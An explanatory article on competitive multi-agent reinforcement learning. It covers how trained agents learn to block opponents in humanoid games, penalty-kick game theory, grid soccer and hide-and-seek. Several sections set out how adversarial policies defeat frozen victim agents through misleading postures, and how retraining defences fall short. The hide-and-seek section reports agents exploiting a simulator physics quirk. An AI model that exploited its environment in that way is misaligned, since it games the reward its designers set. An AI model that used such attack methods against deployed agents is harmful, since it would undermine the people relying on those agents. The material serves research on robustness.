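# How agents trained against each other learn to anticipate and block opponents

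## How competition can teach an agent to block

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward, a number that the designers attach to what happens. In competitive reinforcement learning, two or more of these programs train against each other, usually in a game where one side's gain is the other side's loss. Programs trained this way have learned to obstruct their opponents, sometimes well before the opponent does anything that needs obstructing. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) set up a penalty shoot-out between two simulated humanoids, and the defender learned to move with the kicker and to put its hands and legs in the way of the ball.

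Agents have learned similar behaviour in hide-and-seek, robot soccer, racing and board games, mostly where the designers rewarded little more than the result. Training can reinforce a covering position taken long before any shot, and a few definitions and some arithmetic show how. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the agent will cope with an opponent it has never met, or whether it is anticipating anything.

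### Agents, rewards and values

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions. At each time step it receives an *observation*. The simulated defender observed its own joints, the kicker's position and posture, and where the ball lay relative to the defender and the goalposts. A *policy* turns the observation into an action, such as a set of forces on the joints. Learning changes the policy, which is usually a neural network. The policy often gives probabilities, so the same observation can lead to different actions. The world then advances one step and the agent receives its reward, which is zero for most steps of most games.

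Training aims at the sum of rewards over the whole game, with later rewards counting for less. The name for this sum is the *discounted return*:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰, so it counts about 90% as much as the same reward now. Littman noted in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that γ can be interpreted as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

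The agent also learns a *value function*, or critic, which estimates the discounted return the agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps its current policy. The estimates start out useless and improve as training compares them with what then happens.

All of this works for a single learner in a world with fixed rules. A *Markov game* adds other players. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each player. In the two-player *zero-sum* case the rewards always add up to zero, so a single number will do, which one player tries to raise and the other to lower. The most general version, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, lets each player observe only part of the state,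 as in poker. (Practical training games are often only roughly zero-sum. In the sumo game that Bansal and colleagues built, a draw cost both wrestlers 1,000 points.)

### Why a covering position pays before the shot

Take a defender that loses 1 when it concedes a goal and receives nothing otherwise. The opponent will shoot in ten steps, and γ is 0.99. If the goal is open, the shot goes in 90% of the time, so the defender's situation is worth

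−1 × 0.90 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ −0.81.

If the defender steps into the path of the shot now and stays there, only 20% of shots go in:

−1 × 0.20 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ −0.18.

The step is therefore worth about 0.63, although the reward at the moment of stepping is zero and nobody has kicked anything.

The learner has to discover this number from conceded goals. Its first goals against teach the critic that the situations just before a goal are bad. The critic's estimate for any situation should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the situation that follows, so once the last moment before a goal looks bad, the moment before that starts to look bad too, and the loss works its way backwards. (Some algorithms speed this up by using the returns from whole games. Bansal and colleagues did so, because their main reward arrived only at the end.)

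Training then adjusts the policy by comparing each outcome with the critic's estimate. Suppose the defender currently steps across half of the time. The critic's estimate for its situation is about −0.50, midway between the two outcomes. Stepping across is 0.32 better than that estimate and staying put is 0.32 worse, so training makes stepping across more likely. As the defender steps across more often, the critic's estimate rises toward the outcome of that move, the advantage shrinks, and the policy settles.

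The choice of γ determines how far ahead this reaches, and so how early a defence can form. Littman used 0.9 in his experiments, which makes the same step worth only 0.24. If the shot is fifty steps away, the step is worth 0.42 when γ is 0.99 but less than 0.004 when γ is 0.9.

Before it can learn to block, the defender must also sometimes stand in the right place by chance, but a humanoid with a random policy can't stand at all. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for intermediate behaviour such as moving forward or staying upright. They faded it out over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training, then rewarded the agents only for the result of the contest.

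On this account, the finished policy need not look ahead. Over thousands of conceded goals, training adjusted the agent's behavior based on what happened later, and the policy may have learned only where to stand for a given position of the ball.

### A penalty game with no safe corner

The 20% in that example assumed a striker that shoots into the covered path anyway. A striker that also learns will shoot somewhere else, and then the value of the covering position changes. A one-kick game is enough to see what follows. The striker picks a corner, the keeper picks a corner to guard, and neither sees the other's choice first. These are the chances of a goal:

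| | Keeper guards left | Keeper guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Shot to the left | 20% | 90% |
| Shot to the right | 90% | 40% |

Let the keeper guard left with probability p. A shot to the left then scores with probability 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p), which is 0.9 − 0.7p. A shot to the right scores with probability 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), which is 0.4 + 0.5p. If one of these is higher, the striker will always choose it, so the keeper does best by making them equal:

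0.9 − 0.7p = 0.4 + 0.5p, which gives p = 5/12.

The keeper guards left 5/12 of the time, about 42%, and concedes about 61% of kicks whatever the striker does. The same calculation for the striker gives 5/12 of kicks to the left. Neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, and the 61% is the fair value of the game. The keeper guards the right more often, even though it is the worse shot-stopper there, because each bit of cover on that side stops fewer shots and so more of it is needed.

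Professional footballers come close to this. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that players succeeded equally often with each of their choices, and that their choices followed no pattern from one kick to the next. If either were not true, an opponent could exploit it. *Data*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, summarizes his 1,417 kicks in a table like the one above, with scoring rates of 58% and 70% into the guarded corners and 95% and 93% into the open ones. In the solution to that table, the kicker shoots left 38% of the time. According to a London School of Economics account of his research, real kickers shot left about 40% of the time.

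A keeper trained against a striker that only shoots left learns to guard left every time and concedes 20% of shots. This is its *best response*, the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. In training, it looks far better than the equilibrium keeper, which would concede 61% of the same shots. But against a different striker that shoots right, it concedes 90%.

*Exploitability* measures this weakness as how much more than the game's fair value an opponent can win by playing the best response to a given policy. For the always-left keeper, that is 90% minus 61%, or about 29 goals per hundred kicks. A keeper that picks a side by tossing a fair coin concedes 65% to a striker that always shoots right, so its exploitability is about 4 goals per hundred. The equilibrium keeper's is zero. A keeper's good score against its training opponent is a very poor guide to its exploitability.

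Littman used Q-learning, a standard method that treats the opponent as part of the environment, to train two policies to play soccer on a four-by-five grid. They won 99.4% and 99.5% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. Neither frozen policy won a game against its challenger. Q-learning looks for one best action in each situation, and in this game an opponent can completely block any predictable attack. Littman also trained two policies with an alternative method that plans for the worst-case opponent and can choose actions at random. These won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers, compared with the 50% that a perfect policy would have won.

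In larger games, nobody can look up the best response in a table. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the two usual substitutes. It calculates the best response exactly where the game's rules and payoffs allow, and otherwise trains a second agent against the frozen policy. This second agent, or attacker, is called an *adversarial policy*, and its frozen opponent is the *victim*. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), attackers trained against Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, won about 1.0 unit a round against a version trained for only 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against much later versions. That is real progress, but a trained attacker sets only a lower limit on exploitability, because a better one might have won more.

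Some critics objected to freezing the agent's policy after training. An agent that keeps learning can correct a bad habit once an opponent starts to exploit it, so it may not need to randomise at all. Littman, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, grants that the split between training and testing is awkward, but still thinks it reasonable to want a finished policy that holds up without further learning. That seems right for any agent that has to play its first match against an unfamiliar opponent.

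### Training against copies

*Self-play* means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. This provides opponents at roughly the right level without having to find them, but it doesn't remove the keeper's problem. One of Littman's two winless policies had trained against another learner of the same design.

In the penalty game, the striker and keeper can get stuck in a cycle if each in turn learns the best response to the other's latest version. When the keeper guards left, the striker learns to shoot right. The keeper then learns to guard right, the striker goes back to shooting left, and the keeper goes back to guarding left. Every new version beats the one it trained against, but neither side improves overall.

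In *fictitious self-play*, each side learns against all of the opponent's past versions. The keeper does better guarding left when more than 5/12 of the striker's past shots went left, and better guarding right when fewer did. The striker does better shooting right when the keeper has guarded left more than 5/12 of the time, and better shooting left when it has done so less often. Both fractions therefore swing around 5/12 and gradually settle there. The newest keeper still guards only one corner, though, and only the average over its history is hard to exploit. For this reason, one neural version of the method, which *Reinforcement Learning* includes among its comparisons, trains a separate network to imitate the agent's past behaviour.

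Most large projects use a looser method and sample opponents from a store of old ones. Bansal and colleagues compared several ways of sampling in their sumo game. Humanoids that trained only against the latest opponent won 25% of their matches against the other groups, while those that drew opponents from the more recent half of the history won 63%. For four-legged "ants", sampling from the whole history worked best, with a win rate of 50% compared with 34% for training only against the latest opponent. The researchers guess that an untrained ant can still hinder its opponent in a small arena, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over and its opponent learns nothing.

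*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem, in which agents waste practice on opponents that are too weak or too strong. The remedy it describes is to sample the more challenging past versions more often. *League training* widens the pool further by adding opponents that trained in different ways.

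When self-play works, the competing learners create a sequence of new problems for each other. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call this an *autocurriculum* in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They give the example of a person alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. Once the person learns to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones creates a problem that can occupy people for millennia. In the same way, a striker that learns to avoid a covered corner gives the keeper a new problem to solve. Leibo and colleagues add that new problems can stop appearing. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the same few problems recur forever, as they do for the two penalty-takers above.

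### What "without explicit design" can mean

Researchers call a behaviour *emergent* when training produces it even though no reward term, script or demonstration specifies it. People often shorten this to "nobody designed it", which can mean at least three things.

Saying that competition taught an agent to block can mean that the agent was never rewarded for the manoeuvre itself, which is harder to establish than it sounds. The defender in the penalty shoot-out received 1,000 points for a successful defence, plus 500 if it had touched the ball and 500 if it was still standing. Its early shaping reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but only while it was in front of the goal. So the designers didn't specify how to block, but they did reward being in the right area and making contact. These hints were not enough on their own, because when the designers left the shaping reward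 on throughout training, the defender learned to stand up but never learned to defend.

Saying that competition taught an agent to block can also mean that the agent had no demonstration to copy. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned without human games, so it could not have imitated human play. Leibo and colleagues recount that it still rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that human experts use, then dropped some of them later in training. This meaning is harder to apply to language models, because the text they learn from contains many explanations of how to block.

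In the strictest sense, competition teaches an agent to block only if nobody built an environment that invites blocking. Very few results pass this test. In Littman's grid soccer, a player that tries to enter an occupied square loses the ball to whoever is standing there, so the rules make standing in the way a good defence. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, gave their hide-and-seek agents no reward for touching objects, but they did supply movable boxes, ramps, a way to lock things in place, and an opening phase in which the seekers couldn't move. The agents still had to discover how to use these, which is what makes the result interesting, but the environment was built in a way that made barricades possible.

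### Reacting, predicting and modelling intentions

*Anticipation* is acting on what an opponent is likely to do next. A blocked shot is poor evidence of anticipation, because a defender can block by reaction alone, moving at every step to the line between the ball's current position and the middle of the goal. A defender that predicts motion uses the opponent's speed and posture to estimate where the ball will be in half a second, and goes there. A defender that models intentions has some representation of what the opponent is trying to do, so its forecast can change with the opponent's aim even when the movement so far looks identical.

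Bransen, Janssen and Davis (2025) note in *Stop Guessing* that a penalty takes 500 to 600 milliseconds to reach the goal, which leaves a human goalkeeper little time to react to the kick itself. A keeper can dive early and guess, or dive late and use the kicker's run-up to predict the corner, but then can't reach as far. In the 3,997 kicks with timing data, keepers dived early 61.5% of the time. Solving the game from the paper's payoff table would have them dive late on 87% of kicks, though Bransen and colleagues distrust that figure because not every keeper can dive late effectively.

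About a fifth of the kicks in their full data came from players who watch the keeper and choose a corner in response. The keeper may learn nothing from such a kicker's run-up, because the kicker hasn't chosen a corner yet. It helps to understand the kicker's plan, which is to wait for the keeper to move. But a trained agent could learn to hold still because moving early had let in goals, without representing anybody's plan. Sometimes a record of a kicker's habits is enough. At the 2024 European Championship, the England goalkeeper Jordan Pickford had a list of Swiss penalty-takers taped to his water bottle. He followed its instruction to dive left against Manuel Akanji and saved the penalty.

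The simulated shoot-out is just as ambiguous. Bansal and colleagues saw the kicker dart left and right near the ball, apparently to fool the defender, and such a feint works only if the defender's movements depend on the kicker's. The defender's network had a short memory, so it could in principle have estimated motion from recent steps, but plain reaction would fit what they describe equally well. The equilibrium keeper in the penalty game doesn't even need to react. It guards left 5/12 of the time whoever is shooting, and no striker can score more than the value of the game against it on average.

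## Simulated humanoids: learned blocking, and opponents that win without blocking

The penalty shoot-out is one of four games that Bansal and colleagues built in 2017 in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Their players learned to block, tackle, duck and feint. Two years later, another group froze the published policies and trained new opponents from scratch to beat them. In a game about stopping a runner, the runner failed far more often against one of these opponents, which lay on the floor, than against a blocker that had learned to stand in its way.

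### Four games and two bodies

The players have one of two bodies. The *ant* has four legs and eight powered joints, and it is hard to knock over. The *humanoid* has 17 powered joints and must keep balancing to stay on its feet. The main rewards arrive at the end of each game:

| Game | What the players try to do | Reward for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Two players start face to face, and each tries to reach the opposite side first | Winner +1,000, loser −1,000; both −1,000 if neither arrives |
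| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to reach the far side, and a blocker tries to prevent it | If the runner arrives: runner +1,000, blocker −1,000. If not: runner −1,000, blocker +1,000 if standing and 0 if fallen |
| Sumo | Each player tries to knock the other down or push it out of the ring | Winner +1,000, loser −1,000; both −1,000 for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | A kicker tries to put the ball through a goal, and a keeper defends it | Winner +1,000, loser −1,000; a successful keeper gets 500 more for touching the ball and 500 more for finishing upright |

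Bansal and colleagues added the keeper's two bonuses because they made its saves look more realistic. These bonuses partly specified how the keeper defended, and it also lost immediately if it strayed too far from the goal. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass had more freedom. It got no bonus for touching the runner, but it had to be standing at the end to earn its 1,000 points.

### Fading out the early reward

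Bansal and colleagues call their early shaping reward the *exploration reward*, and they gradually replaced it with the reward for the result. At step t, the player receives

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)·[t = T]·R.

Here sₜ is the exploration reward, R is the reward for the result, and T is the last step of the game. The square bracket equals 1 at the last step and 0 otherwise. The weight α falls linearly to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or the first 1,000 in Kick and Defend, after which agents receive only the reward for the result. When α is 0.5, a winning blocker gets half of the exploration reward at each step and 500 points at the end.

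The exploration reward gives a humanoid 5 points for each step it spends upright and subtracts 5 for each step it doesn't, with small deductions for effort and hard impacts. Runners and kickers also earn points for moving forward and lose points for being far from the goal or the ball. The blocker instead earns more the farther the runner is from the goal, and the keeper earns more the farther away the ball is. So from the start of training through roughly its first tenth, the designers rewarded both defenders for holding off the attack. Bansal and colleagues stress that no reward term describes many of the complex behaviours that appeared later, and that is true of specific moves such as a raised arm or a feint.

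To check how much of the final behaviour came from the early exploration reward, they also trained some players that kept it throughout. Players whose exploration reward was faded out clearly beat these players in Sumo and in both roles of Kick and Defend. The Sumo players that kept the reward just stood up and moved toward the centre of the ring. The kicker that kept it carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it, which a normally trained keeper stopped easily. The Sumo result is unsurprising because, at 5 points a step, standing for 200 steps earns 1,000 points, as much as a win, and knocking the opponent down ends the match and stops the exploration reward.

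### What the players learned to do

The ants in Run to Goal are the clearest example of agents learning to block without a reward for blocking. Their exploration reward depended only on their own movement and distance from the goal, and their final reward only on who arrived first. They still learned to block each other and to topple the opponent with their legs. Humanoids in the same game mostly tried to avoid each other and run fast, perhaps because collisions make them lose their balance.

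In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise a hand to stop the runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck. Sumo humanoids learned to hold a stable stance and knock opponents over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler learned to charge and the other to step aside at the edge of the ring. The kicker learned to reach the ball from varying positions, kick it high, and feint.

All of this comes from watching the trained players, and Bansal and colleagues note that different random seeds (the numbers that fix a training run's chance events) often gave somewhat different behaviour. They didn't measure whether the blocker raised its hand before the runner had committed to a path. In You Shall Not Pass, the networks had no memory, and each player observed the other's position and joint angles but not its speed, so if the blocker was predicting anything, it had to do so from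 the runner's posture at a single moment.

Some of what the players learned was useful even without an opponent. Bansal and colleagues put a Sumo-trained humanoid by itself in a simulated wind, with its observations of the opponent set to zero. In the weakest wind, it lasted an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95 steps. Sumo training had evidently taught the humanoid to withstand pushes it had not encountered before.

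### Old opponents and overfitting

Bansal and colleagues first trained each player against the latest version of its opponent. In Run to Goal, one ant became more skilled early in training and the other never caught up, so they switched to randomly chosen older versions of the opponent, which made training more stable.

To find out how old the opponents should be, the researchers numbered the versions from the start of training to the latest, v, and picked opponents uniformly at random from versions δv to v. With δ = 1, the player meets only the latest version, and with δ = 0 it can meet any version. The Sumo humanoids trained with δ = 0.5 had the highest win rate and lost 17% of their matches against the other groups. Those trained against only the latest version won 25% and lost 53%, while those trained against the whole history won 35% and lost 54%.

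Even so, long training produced players that did well against opponents they had trained against and badly against others, including opponents that differed only in their random seed. Similarly, a kicker that always trained with the ball in one place could score only from there, but a kicker that faced a lot of random variation from the start never learned to kick. Bansal and colleagues solved this by starting with a little variation and increasing it.

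To vary the opponents, they trained three policies together, each playing against randomly chosen members of the group. They then matched the best of these against the best of three policies trained separately. The group-trained humanoid won significantly more often, but group training made little difference for ants. Because the policies in the group all came from the same training method, this result is little evidence of how they would do against opponents trained specifically to beat them.

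### A blocker that doesn't block

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents that win without blocking. They froze the published policies for a runner, kicker or wrestler, so that these victims no longer learned, and trained a new opponent against them from a random start. The opponent was rewarded only at the end of the game, positively for a win and negatively for a loss or tie. Training took 20 million steps, or about eight hours on four processor cores. This was less than 3% of the victims' own training, which had taken between 680 and 1,360 million steps.

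The opponents had no exploration reward to help them stand up. In an interview with Filan (2020), Adam Gleave said he had expected the attempt to fail, but his colleague Michael Dennis had insisted on trying it. The defending side has an advantage because it wins by default if the attacker fails. A blocker that can't stand can still win if the runner falls over, which gives training something to reinforce.

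Gleave and colleagues give these win rates in their slides, for a victim facing first the opponent from the original study and then the adversary:

| Game | Original opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 71% | 63% |

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary dropped to the ground, stayed there and contorted its limbs, and the runner fell over without the two touching. The adversary in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground and did not try to save the ball. In Sumo, the adversary would lose immediately if it fell, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three frozen wrestlers fell over in 88% of its matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the kneeling adversary won 62% and 45% of its matches, less than the ordinary opponents did.

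Gleave and colleagues had changed some of the rules in ways that made it easier to win without blocking. Their blocker wins whenever the runner fails to cross, even if the blocker has fallen, whereas under the original rules a fallen blocker got 0 points instead of 1,000. In their version of Sumo, a player that falls loses even if the opponent never touched it, whereas the original rules treated that as a tie. But the runner's task was the same under both sets of rules, and the runner went from crossing about half of the time to crossing 14% of the time.

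Other groups have found similar results, though their win rates differ. Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a re-implementation, reports that its adversary won 81% of its games in Kick and Defend, where the kicker seemed to forget to kick. Its Sumo adversaries won 70%, 12% and 36%, depending on the victim. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) reran the original attack, which won 56% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 38% for the ordinary blocker, and 48% in Kick and Defend, compared with 28% for the ordinary keeper. The ordinary keeper won 80% in the original slides, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly, but in both the adversary wins more often than the player that learned to defend.

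### Hiding the opponent

The runner has no trouble with most fallen blockers, and only particular postures make it fall. Gleave and colleagues tested whether it had lost because it had never seen a body lying in a heap, using one humanoid that moved at random and one that exerted no force. Each won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. The runner had probably seen plenty of fallen bodies, because its training opponents included early versions that could barely stand. In Kick and Defend the two humanoids won 30 to 50% of the time, so a kicker often fails even against a keeper that does nothing useful.

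Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent. They left the runner's policy unchanged but replaced its observation of the blocker with a fixed one, showing the blocker roughly where it stands at the start of a game. These are the blocker's win rates:

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner sees a fixed starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Original blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Against an ordinary blocker, the runner does much worse when blindfolded, so it has learned to use what it sees. Against the adversary, the blindfolded runner wins 99% of the time. The adversary therefore beats the normal runner by affecting what it sees, and does almost nothing to obstruct it physically. The adversary beats the normal runner, which does better than the blindfolded runner against ordinary blockers, and the blindfolded runner beats the adversary. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic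 attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares this cycle to rock-paper-scissors and finds it surprising, because professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs.

Bui and colleagues tried the reverse and blinded the blocker by setting all its observations of the runner to zero. The ordinary blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, while their copy of the original adversary dropped only from 56% to 48%. The zeros themselves may have disrupted the ordinary blocker's play, so its drop could exaggerate how closely it was following the runner. Still, it clearly needed to see the runner, whereas the adversary had learned a routine that works on this runner almost regardless of what the runner does. In Sumo, however, the adversary won 22% of its matches when it could see its opponent and none when it couldn't.

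Bui and colleagues also trained a separate network, the *imitator*, to copy the victim's behaviour, and gave the attacker its prediction of the victim's next action. The best version won 89% of games in Kick and Defend and 72% in humanoid Sumo, compared with 80% and 36% for an earlier attack without such predictions. In You Shall Not Pass it won 67%, one point less than the earlier attack. This fits the blindfold test, since predicting the runner's next move helps little if the attacker can win without watching the runner.

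### Inside the runner's network, and the size of the body

Gleave and colleagues also looked at the victim's *activations*, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network as it chooses an action. They recorded 128 of these numbers at each of 20,000 steps against an ordinary opponent and fitted a statistical model of which combinations were typical. They then used the model to measure how typical the victim's activations were against other opponents. The activations were least typical against the adversary. Against unfamiliar ordinary opponents, they looked nearly normal, except in humanoid Sumo.

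However, random opponents produced activations only slightly more typical than the adversary's, and the runner beat them almost every time. The adversary does put the runner's network in an unfamiliar state, but that alone is not enough to make the runner fall, and it doesn't explain what goes wrong. Unusual activations would also be a poor way to detect an adversary, because harmless opponents produce them too.

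Gleave and colleagues found that adversaries in Sumo won much less often with ants than with humanoids. The victim observes 24 numbers about the position of a humanoid opponent's joints and 15 about an ant's, so they took the result as support for the idea that more dimensions give an adversary more ways to confuse its victim. But ants are also much more stable, as Gleave acknowledged when he spoke to Filan, and this could also explain the result. Filan suggested separating the two explanations by having an ant attack a humanoid, but the original study had no policies trained for that match.

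Later experiments support a weaker version of the idea. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used Simple Push, a game in which a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor has to work it out. The attack failed in the plain game but succeeded once the researchers let the players send each other one of 50 signals, even though the signals had no effect on the physics. An adversary playing the defender then scored almost twice as much as an ordinary defender, while one playing the aggressor gained little. Czempin and Gleave suspect this is because the aggressor must watch the defender to find the target, which lets the defender mislead it.

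Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in a task with far fewer dimensions and no physical contact. In their simulation, a robot carried two boxes to a cart while a human moved about on the other side of a road that neither could cross. Robots trained beside a human that moved at random scored close to the maximum of 6. Lim and Soh then trained the human to lower the robot's score. The human learned to loiter near a corner of the map, and the robot stopped moving. One robot's average score fell by 6.05 when it faced a human trained against a different robot.

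The human's position was irrelevant to the robots' task, but their networks had never learned to ignore it. During training, the human had moved in random steps and stayed in a small part of the map, so the robots had little experience of it anywhere else. When Lim and Soh trained robots beside a human that walked for 5 to 15 steps before turning, and so covered much more of the map, the effect disappeared and every pairing averaged at least 5.27. Such coverage is easy to arrange when the other agent is a point on a map, but a humanoid can hold its limbs in far more ways than any training run will cover.

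### What retraining repaired

To fix this, Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to deal with the ordinary blocker. A runner that split its practice games evenly between the two did better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of the time, up from 48% before retraining. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that help against ordinary opponents but are easy to manipulate, and that retraining made it stop using some of them.

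They then froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack. According to slides by Gleave and colleagues, a new adversary won 88% of the time against the retrained runner and 76% against the original. It also lies on the ground, but it trips the runner. This is closer to blocking, because the new adversary has to get in the runner's way.

Bui and colleagues got better scores by retraining runners against their stronger attacker. One retrained runner won 88% of its games against that attacker, up from 33%, and 72% against the ordinary blocker, up from 62%. Those results don't measure performance against a new attacker, which is where the earlier repair failed. Go programs have the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a program trained this way for nine rounds still lost 81% of its games to a new attacker.

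Practising against a wider range of opponents makes an agent harder to attack. Czempin and Gleave trained agents against groups of 20 to 80 opponents in Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Attackers generally had to train for longer before they started beating agents trained against larger groups. But each opponent trains for as long as the main agent, so a group of 80 requires 81 times as much computing as ordinary self-play. In Simple Push, using more than two opponents brought no significant improvement.

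Researchers have since proposed defences with mathematical guarantees, including in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023), but defences are still limited. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that a retraining defence called PATROL works when one victim faces one adversary in a zero-sum game and the defender has prior knowledge. Researchers still use the humanoid games, and the tests in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) include three of them, along with simulated highway driving.

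### What the runner had learned about blockers

The runner had learned more than how to beat one particular opponent. It used what it saw of an ordinary blocker to get past, and it also beat humanoids that flailed at random or lay still. But if it had represented what a blocker is trying to do, it should have easily got past an opponent that was on the ground and out of reach. The runner was physically able to cross, as it showed when blindfolded.

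Gleave told Filan his best guess was that self-play teaches a player to use any cue that helps against its opponent, whether or not the cue is reliable. For example, the way a keeper faces may predict which way it will dive, so the kicker learns to step the other way. An adversary that exaggerates this cue by twisting its body can make the kicker adjust so much that it loses its balance. On this account, the kicker was anticipating in the narrow sense of predicting movement from posture, and the adversary exploited the prediction. Gleave made clear that nobody had established this.

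It is also hard to tell whether a victim fails because it misreads the opponent or because it can't stay upright. A person who misreads a goalkeeper kicks the ball to the wrong side but rarely falls over. In these humanoids, a single network handles both balance and the response to the opponent, so misreading the opponent can directly disrupt the legs. The victims' balance wasn't poor in general. Gleave told Filan that the original team had pushed one of them with random forces and it coped well.

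Gleave also had some sympathy for the frozen victim. He said that if somebody could erase his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. That seems fair, so an adversary's success alone can't show that the victim understood nothing. The blindfold test is much stronger evidence, because the runner lost to an opponent that it would have beaten by ignoring it.

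Ordinary self-play was unlikely to find this weakness. Gleave's team took an opponent that already won often and continued training it against the frozen victim, but it did not improve. The two players had reached strategies that small changes could not improve, and the successful adversaries were trained from a random start far from those strategies. A runner and a blocker that train only against each other can also share a weakness, and training does not push either one to correct it until some opponent exploits it.

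All of this concerns how well attackers understand defenders, and the learned blocking itself has been tested less. In the published attacks by Gleave and colleagues, the adversary always plays the blocker or keeper, never the runner or kicker. They tried both sides in early experiments and concentrated on the keeper because it worked slightly better. Gleave suspected that a kicker could also learn to make a keeper malfunction, but thought it would be harder to train because the kicker would still have to get up and score.

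## Hide-and-seek: six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy

The simulated humanoids could block only with their bodies. Baker and colleagues, at the AI company OpenAI, also gave their agents boxes and ramps, and gave the hiders time to arrange them before the seekers could move. After roughly 110 million games, the hiders were using that time to lock the ramps far from their shelter so the seekers couldn't use them to climb in. This is one of the clearest examples of blocking in advance, but it's much less clear that the hiders were predicting anything.

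### The rules

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with two ramps, three to nine boxes, and walls and rooms that differ from game to game. A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if no seeker can see any of the hiders and −1 otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points if they go too far outside an 18-metre square.

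The agents are spheres, so unlike the humanoids they never have to keep their balance. Each can move, grab and drag an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so the seekers can't move a ramp that the hiders have locked.

An agent observes the positions and speeds of objects and other agents only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and no wall blocks the view. It also has range sensors, a memory, and a countdown of the preparation time. Hiders and seekers use the same network, which receives the agent's team as one of its inputs. Only the critic receives information about the whole arena, and it is used only during training.

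### From running away to box surfing

In the first phase, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. The whole team lost a point when any hider was visible, so blocking the seekers' view worked better than running. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to push boxes together or against walls during the preparation phase and lock them there. Each hider often fetched its own box.

The seekers couldn't reach hiders in a locked shelter by chasing them. After another 75 million games, they learned to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump inside. About 10 million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them before building the shelter, so the seekers couldn't use them.

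Baker and colleagues expected this fourth phase to be the last, since the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the fifth phase was the first to surprise the team. After about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to drag a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers called this *box surfing*.

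Box surfing works because the simulator applies the force of an agent's move action directly to its body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Grabbing an object ties the agent to it, so a seeker that grabs the box it is standing on and then moves takes the box along. A real person standing on a crate can't pull it along, because their feet push it back as hard as their hands pull it forward. The seeker needs the ramp only to get onto the box, so a locked ramp works as well as an unlocked one.

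The hiders responded by locking every unused box before they built the shelter. This sixth phase began after 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine. The strategy was only partly effective, and the hiders' average reward kept falling after they learned it. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

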